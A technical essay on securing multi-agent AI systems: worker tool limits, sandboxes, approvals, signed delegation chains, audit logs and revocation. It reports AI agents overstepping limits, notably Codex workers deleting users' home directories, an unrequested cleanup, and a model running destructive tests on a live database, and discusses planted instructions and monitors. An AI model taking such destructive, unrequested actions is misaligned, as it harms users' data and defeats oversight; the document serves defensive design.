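The products partly protect against the failures in the second and third rows. OpenHands can combine the model's rating with those of other checkers and act on the worst rating. If Guardian times out or returns an unreadable answer, Codex treats the action as refused.

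Between April and July 2026, Barbaste and colleagues saw developers move rules about behaviour out of prompts and into configuration. A rule in configuration is easier to find and change, but it becomes a hard limit only if the software reads it and blocks actions that break it.

Workers also complicate approvals, because a background worker may have nobody to ask. Claude Code denies approval requests from background workers, while an ordinary foreground worker can still ask the user. OpenCode rejects every approval request when it runs without a person present. Refusing is the right default for `issue_payment`, but the drafter then needs a way to report that its work is waiting for approval.

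Claude Code's list of 16 tools includes two shells, so what a worker can reach depends mostly on the permission rules and the sandbox. OpenCode tries to control the shell by parsing each command. If the user chooses "always allow" for a `git commit` command, OpenCode allows later commands that begin with `git commit` and still checks `git push` separately. But OpenCode has no sandbox, so any program an approved command starts has the full permissions of the user's account.

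Codex and Gemini CLI have sandboxes for Linux, macOS and Windows, and Claude Code offers one as an option. Pi's developers deliberately left one out. They argue that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary", and that users who want isolation should run Pi inside something built for it. The argument is fair, but their choice leaves protection to users, many of whom will never set it up.

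### How OpenDev restricts its workers

OpenDev is an open-source coding agent for the terminal. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), written by its developer, explains that early versions had a separate class of program for each kind of agent, such as planning, exploring code or building web pages. This did not work when a worker needed a mixture of abilities, such as planning a web page and also building it.

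OpenDev now uses one class for every agent. What distinguishes a worker is its instructions, its model and its list of allowed tools. When somebody defines a worker, the software builds it in four steps:

1. It reads the list of allowed tools. If there isn't one, it uses a fixed set of safe tools.
2. It copies the general settings and changes the model if the definition names a different one.
3. It creates the agent and gives it descriptions of the allowed tools only.
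4. It adds the worker's own instructions.

The first step has a fail-safe default. The main agent gets every tool when it has no tool list, and a simpler design might have done the same for workers.

The worker sees only the tools on its list, and each job starts with an empty history. But all the agents share one tool registry, which carries out their calls. Hiding a tool's description makes a model unlikely to call it, but a planted instruction could still supply the tool's name. A designer who copies this approach should therefore have the registry also check every call against the worker's list.

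Restricted tool lists are one of five layers of protection in Bui's OpenDev. The others are instructions in the prompt, user approval, checks inside the tools (such as a blocklist of dangerous commands), and scripts that users can write to block or change a call. A worker has access to the same approval and undo systems as the main agent. If the user has permanently approved a kind of command, that approval presumably applies to the worker too, so it's worth reviewing saved approvals before adding a worker.

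Bui also had to change the point at which OpenDev builds an agent's prompt. OpenDev used to build it on the first request, which caused a delay and meant that tools added later didn't appear until somebody refreshed the list. It now builds everything at the start and rebuilds it when the available tools change. A worker under a sub-contract should therefore see the tools on its current list, not an older one.

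### The July 2026 deletions

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026 with an "ultra" mode that can delegate work to other models, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The next day, the investor Matt Shumer used this mode in Codex for a cleanup task on a Mac. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026), a worker assigned to review got the value of `$HOME` wrong and ran a command that began deleting Shumer's home directory. Most of the files were gone by the time Shumer stopped it.

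Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained the error in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. The model tries to point `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's personal files, at a temporary directory, but mistakenly deletes the real home directory instead. This is easy to do in a shell, because if a single line both sets `$HOME` to a new location and deletes `$HOME`, the shell can fill in the old location before the change takes effect.

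Sottiaux said the deletions happened most often when users had turned on full access and were running Codex without its sandbox or automatic review. In *The Agentic Blast Radius*, a commentary on the incidents, Vaughan (2026) found no reported deletion in which the sandbox or approvals were on. OpenAI's March 2026 documentation describes a more cautious "Auto" setting, in which Codex can change files in its working folder but has to ask before editing anything outside it. That would have protected Shumer's other files, unless the working folder was the home directory.

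The narrowing rule would not have helped, because it allows a supervisor with full access to start workers with full access. Codex does this by default, since each worker inherits its parent's sandbox and execution policy. The workers should have been limited to the access their tasks required. A reviewer usually needs to read files but rarely needs to delete them. A cleanup worker does need to delete files, but a sub-contract could have confined it to one temporary directory.

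Xu and colleagues cited this case as an example of limits getting lost in delegation. The published explanation fits that only loosely, because the immediate cause was a wrong path rather than a forgotten instruction. Repeating "delete only temporary files" in the handoff might not have helped, since the worker had apparently misidentified the files as temporary. Another user, Joey Kudish, gave an account that is closer to a failed handoff. Kudish told followers that Sol finished the requested task, began a cleanup nobody had asked for, and passed a wrong or incomplete path to a worker, which started deleting files from the home directory. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that Kudish recovered the files from backups.

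OpenAI's response used several kinds of control. Vaughan notes that a Codex release on 16 July recognised more forms of forced deletion. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), relaying a report in The Decoder, adds that by 20 August Codex checked a deletion's target before carrying it out, and OpenAI had closed off one way users could enter full access unintentionally. An unsigned summary, Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, also mentions instructions not to reuse variables like `$HOME` and further safety training for the model.

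The check on the target is the most useful of these because it works even when the model is confident and wrong, but it covers only one kind of damage. That same month, the developer Bruno Lemos lost the contents of a live database when Sol, in its own words, "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". A check on file paths would probably have let those tests run, but an agent without the database's password could not have accessed it.

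## What must be recorded for an audit?

After an incident like the July deletions, someone has to find out which agent acted and who had allowed it to. Ordinary logs are a poor guide. As O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That* points out, they may show that one service called another, but not that anyone authorised the delegation. An auditor who picks one action from the invoice job should be able to answer five questions about it:

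- Who authorised the action?
- Which handoffs did that authority pass through?
- Which version of which contract applied?
- How much of the budget remained?
- What evidence justified accepting the result?

### The record of one payment

Suppose the drafter adds a payment of €6,000 for invoice 7 to the batch. The supplier is the one owed €12,000 across the two halves. The record could look like this:

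| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | At 09:22 the drafter called `draft_batch`; line 7 would pay €6,000 to supplier S-014 for invoice 7 |
| Authorised by | The finance officer, who signed version 1 of the global contract at 09:00 |
| Handoffs | Officer to supervisor to drafter, with the supervisor's signature on the drafter's grant |
| Contract | Version 1 of the drafter's sub-contract, derived from version 1 of the global contract |
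| Budget before the call | 31,000 of 45,000 tokens, 6 of 6 calls, 3 of 5 minutes |
| Source of the amount | Row 7 from Matcher A, under version 1 of its sub-contract |
| Evidence for accepting it | The amount agrees with order 2207 to the cent, and S-014 appears among the flags |
| Monitor's decision | Allowed, because the call fits both the drafter's sub-contract and the original request |
| Approval | Pending, so nobody may call `issue_payment` |

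The version numbers matter if the officer changes a rule partway through. When the flagging limit falls from €10,000 to €8,000, the checker gets version 2 of its contract. Not flagging a supplier owed €9,000 is correct under version 1 but wrong under version 2.

The record has to trace where both authority and information came from. The authority to draft the payment came from the officer through the supervisor, but the amount came from Matcher A through the checker. An auditor needs both trails because a drafter with valid authority could still draft a payment from an invented row. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates the graph of who delegated authority to whom from the graph of where information came from.

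### How a signed chain works

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed a message and whether it has changed since. *AGENTCAP* builds its delegation chains from such signatures. For the drafter's call, the process would be:

1. The policy engine, which is software outside the agents, issues the supervisor a signed token for `draft_batch`. The token names the agent, action, resource, purpose and session, and limits the number of calls and the token's lifetime.
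2. The supervisor writes a token for the drafter and signs it. The action and resource must stay the same, the calls and lifetime may not increase, and the number of further handoffs must fall.
3. The drafter presents its token when it calls the tool.
4. The verifier starts with the drafter's token. It checks the supervisor's signature, compares the limits with a copy of the parent's limits from the time of the handoff, and checks that nobody has revoked the token.
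5. It repeats these checks at every handoff up the chain, then checks the policy engine's signature on the original token.

The verifier checks every link again at each call, because someone may have revoked a grant since the last check. The call goes ahead only if every link is valid.

Requiring the resource to stay the same is stricter than the usual narrowing rule. A supervisor with a token for all 40 invoices couldn't narrow it to invoices 1 to 20 for Matcher A, and would have to ask the policy engine for a separate token. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a format that avoids this by letting any holder tighten the limits on a tool's arguments without contacting the issuer.

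*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that signatures expose impersonation and tampering but don't link one agent's message to the one before it. Without that link, someone could pair the drafter's grant with a genuine grant from last month's job. Each token in *SentinelAgent* (2026) therefore includes a fingerprint of its parent token.

A signature's value as audit evidence also depends on who holds the key. In *HDP* (2026), a protocol for tracing agents' actions back to a person, each handoff's signature covers all the earlier handoffs, so nobody can alter or insert one unnoticed. But version 0.1 uses the issuer's key for every signature, so the signature on a supervisor's handoff isn't independent evidence that the supervisor approved it. None of the protocol's seven verification steps compares a worker's permissions with its supervisor's.

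### What a linked log proves

A signed chain shows what agents were free to do, and a log shows what they did. In a hash-linked log, like the one Li and colleagues use for their signed limits, each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry before. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) describes how to build one. A server signs an opening entry that identifies the session, and the fingerprint of this entry is ℓ₀. Each later entry eⱼ gets the link

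ℓⱼ = Hash(eⱼ ∥ ℓⱼ₋₁),

where ∥ joins two pieces of data. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs for which Hash gives the same output. When the session ends, the server signs the last link. An auditor recomputes all the links and checks the signatures at both ends.

If someone deletes or moves the log entry for the checker's email to a supplier, the links between entries no longer match from that point on. Each entry also names the agent that acted, and the entry for starting a worker identifies that worker, so the auditor can reconstruct the tree of agents.

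The links don't prove that the log is complete, because an action that was never logged leaves no gap. *AGENTCAP* reduces this risk by making each decision and its log entry in the same branch of the code. It also puts the entry's identifier into the token before signing the token, so a missing entry can be detected from the token that refers to it.

Even with the links, the server that keeps the log could rewrite the whole session before signing the last link. Sending each link to an outside party during the work would prevent this.

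Special hardware can also reduce the trust an auditor must place in the log's keeper. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* describes an open specification in which the processor certifies records of an agent's activity. The Agentic AI Foundation cautions that researchers have extracted the keys behind such guarantees with equipment costing less than $1,000, though this requires physical access to the machine. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), no complete method yet exists for combining these guarantees along a chain of agents on different machines.

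### Costs and tests

Checking a chain takes very little time compared with calling a model. *AGENTCAP* reports a median of 0.15 milliseconds for a three-level chain over 10,000 runs. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) reports less than a millisecond for a chain of five handoffs, each of which adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token. In a working team of agents, the *AIP* system added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. Both papers' results are in line with the 0.22 milliseconds per handoff that *Access Control for Agentic AI* cites.

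Other designs are slower. A prototype in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) took about 5.1 milliseconds per handoff with all its protections on, and its messages grew to 3.9 kilobytes. In *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026), verification time rose from about 7 milliseconds without delegation to about 51 with three levels of delegation. At 51 milliseconds per check, verifying the 60 tool calls in the invoice job would add only about three seconds.

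The security tests are less informative than the timings. *AGENTCAP* rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in another session, and Prakash's system rejected all 600 attacks. Neither result shows how well either system would resist an attacker who studies it and adapts. *AGENTCAP* leaves that test to future work.

The Agent2Agent prototype rejected 14 of 15 attacks. The one it accepted added an action to a delegated scope, which narrowing is supposed to prevent. A supervisor can validly sign a grant that is too broad, so a verifier must compare permissions as well as check signatures.

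### Withdrawing authority during the work

If the officer cancels the job, the grants that agents already hold must stop working. In BIAN's *Integration Guide*, written for banks, revoking a supervisor's token also cancels its workers' tokens. *AGENTCAP*'s check of the whole chain has the same effect.

Revocation is hard to combine with offline checking. Several proposed standards let a service verify a chain without contacting the issuer, which is fast and works even when the issuer is down. But a signature stays valid after someone cancels the grant, so the service needs either an up-to-date list of cancellations or grants that expire quickly. For example, *AGENTCAP*'s sample rule for sending money allows one call within 30 seconds.

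Cancelling a grant can also be too drastic a response to a suspicion. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, distinguish the authority D that a worker has received from the authority E(t) that it may use at time t, with

E(t) ⊆ D.

E(t) can shrink when a monitor reports a problem and recover later, but it can never exceed D. Suppose a monitor reports that the supervisor may have followed a planted instruction. The checker's grant still includes both its tools, but the policy could allow `check_anomalies` and block `email_supplier`. If the policy requires a report on the supervisor's condition and that report is missing or out of date, the system refuses the action.

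Warnings can also pass from a worker to its supervisor. If Matcher A reads a planted instruction, the system can restrict the supervisor in work that depends on Matcher A without affecting the supervisor's other jobs.

The checker relies on Matcher A's rows but got its authority from the supervisor, so the two workers are on separate delegation paths. Under Khan and Syed's definitions, the warning wouldn't automatically reach the checker. To ensure that it does, a designer would have to treat the whole invoice job as one branch, or track data as well as authority.

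Khan and Syed present worked examples but no measurements. They acknowledge that the design can't interrupt a call in progress or undo a finished one. If the checker sends an email one second before the cancellation reaches the monitor, the email can't be recalled. The record should therefore include both when the officer cancelled and when the monitor received the cancellation. Otherwise, an auditor can't tell whether the cancellation arrived late or the monitor failed to act on it.

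*AGENTCAP* also withdraws authority automatically, using a trust score that starts at 0.8. Each refused request or abnormal result multiplies the score by 0.7, while each normal result closes only 1% of the gap to 1. The sample rule for sending money requires a score of at least 0.8, so a single refusal removes that permission, and an agent that was at the starting score needs 79 normal results to regain it. In a job with 60 tool calls, an honest mistake could stop the agent from sending money for the rest of the job. The token records the score at the time of issue, so an auditor can see how close the agent was to losing a permission.

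### What current protocols carry

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, has a counterpart called Agent2Agent (A2A) for passing tasks between agents. Prakash notes that neither verifies an agent's identity. Many systems add OAuth, but its token exchange doesn't record everything an auditor needs either:

| Protocol | What it provides | What an auditor would still lack |
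|---|---|---|
| MCP | Access tokens tied to a particular server | The purpose of each call and the source of its arguments |
| A2A | Tasks and results, with a way to pause for authorisation | Who originally asked, and the limits of any permission given |
| OAuth token exchange | A nested list of the agents involved | The limits at each handoff and each delegator's consent |
| Recent drafts for internet standards | Signed chains in which authority can only narrow | An agreed format that most services accept |

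AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that version 1.0 of A2A, released in March 2026, lets a task pause for authorisation. The protocol doesn't define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes other gaps that the data company Eon found when it moved three of its agents onto A2A. Eon reports that the protocol doesn't carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about sources for a second person to check an answer, though the company would choose A2A again.

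*OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026) identifies a problem with OAuth token exchange: the authorisation server alone assembles the list of agents, without separate proof from each agent that delegated. *Agent Delegation Chain* adds that the list is for information only, so it can't provide the narrowing that OAuth lacks.

Both of these documents are drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. Another draft, *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026), would require every handoff to narrow the one before, let a verifier check the whole chain, and attach the conditions of each grant. These drafts are only proposals, and in September 2026 *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026) was still an individual submission that was not in any IETF publication stream. The drafts also define different formats, so a service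 built for one may not be able to read a chain written in another.

### What a perfect record can't show

For the missing €12,000, the log would show valid signatures, two fulfilled contracts and no refused actions. To find the mistake, an auditor would also need the full text of the contracts and the result of the joint check.

In *AGENTCAP*'s tests, some attacks succeeded even though the software enforced the policy correctly. With GPT-4o, its defences reduced the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 45.63% to 5.09%. Some of the remaining attacks put the attacker's value into an argument the policy didn't protect, and others used a field the policy hadn't marked as untrusted. In these cases, the log would show valid authority for the attacker's action.

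A token shows that an agent had permission to act, but not why it wanted to. The model declares the purpose in an *AGENTCAP* token, and this prevents the agent from using the token for anything unrelated. But the model may be following a planted instruction when it declares that purpose.

A full log can also create a privacy problem, because it copies whatever the agents read and send. *Authorization Without Disclosure* describes a bank whose auditor must verify every agent's authority, though the bank may not disclose its customers' business. One answer is to log fingerprints instead of contents. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) proposes a receipt that identifies a call's inputs and outputs by fingerprint and also records who acted and who delegated.

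Plain fingerprints don't hide short values well. A German bank account number has at most ten digits, so someone who knows the bank can compute the fingerprints of all ten billion possibilities and look for a match. A function that also uses a key, such as HMAC, prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

Fingerprints also limit what an auditor can check. The auditor can use one to confirm that an invoice is the one Matcher A read, but only if someone still has the invoice. Once the company deletes it, the auditor can still check the permissions but not the amount.

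### Who answers for a worker's failure?

An auditor can use Meyer's preconditions and postconditions to determine whether a supervisor or its worker broke their contract. But software can't pay compensation, so a person or company has to be held responsible for the failure.

The case for blaming the supervisor is that it divided the task and wrote the terms, and a worker that followed a bad contract did what it was supposed to do. In practice, this means blaming the supervisor's developer or the organisation that deployed the supervisor. The developer can reply that it never saw the invoice task and didn't decide which tools the agents would have.

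Surapani and colleagues assign operational responsibility to the operator, the organisation that selects the models and tools, sets the policies and provides the credentials. Their argument is strong because the operator can prevent many failures that neither the user nor the developer can. For example, the operator can withhold `issue_payment` from every worker and test the supervisor before relying on it.

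The operator often keeps the logs, so the party with the most to lose may control the evidence. Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, proposes that the user sign the permitted scope, the time window and a fingerprint of the operator's instructions. The system publishes this receipt in an append-only log before the agents start. If the operator later changes its instructions, they no longer match the receipt.

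The same receipt can count against the user. If the officer signed a request that allowed payment without approval, the operator can cite the signature. But a signature doesn't prove that the officer understood the request, because people approve most permission prompts and may not read them closely. Holding the officer responsible is fairer if the approval screen showed the amount, the flag and the reason for it.

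The July deletions show why a single culprit can be hard to find, since the users' settings, Codex's defaults and the model's error all contributed. For the invoice job, a reasonable division of responsibility might be:

| Failure | What the record shows | Who should probably answer |
|---|---|---|
| The checker uses a list of only 19 rows | Matcher A broke its contract, and no software rejected the list | The operator |
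| Nobody flags the supplier owed €12,000 | Both matchers fulfilled contracts that didn't cover the combined total | The operator, and perhaps the developer if it sold the supervisor for such work |
| A worker pays before approval | The worker's grant allowed something the officer's request forbade | The operator |
| The officer approves a payment despite a clear warning | The approval screen displayed the warning | The officer |

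Responsibility is hardest to settle when a worker belongs to another company, because each company may have only its own part of the record. *AGENTCAP* leaves delegation between independently run agents to future work. Before the job starts, the two companies would need to agree on who keeps the complete record, who can inspect it and who pays if the worker fails.
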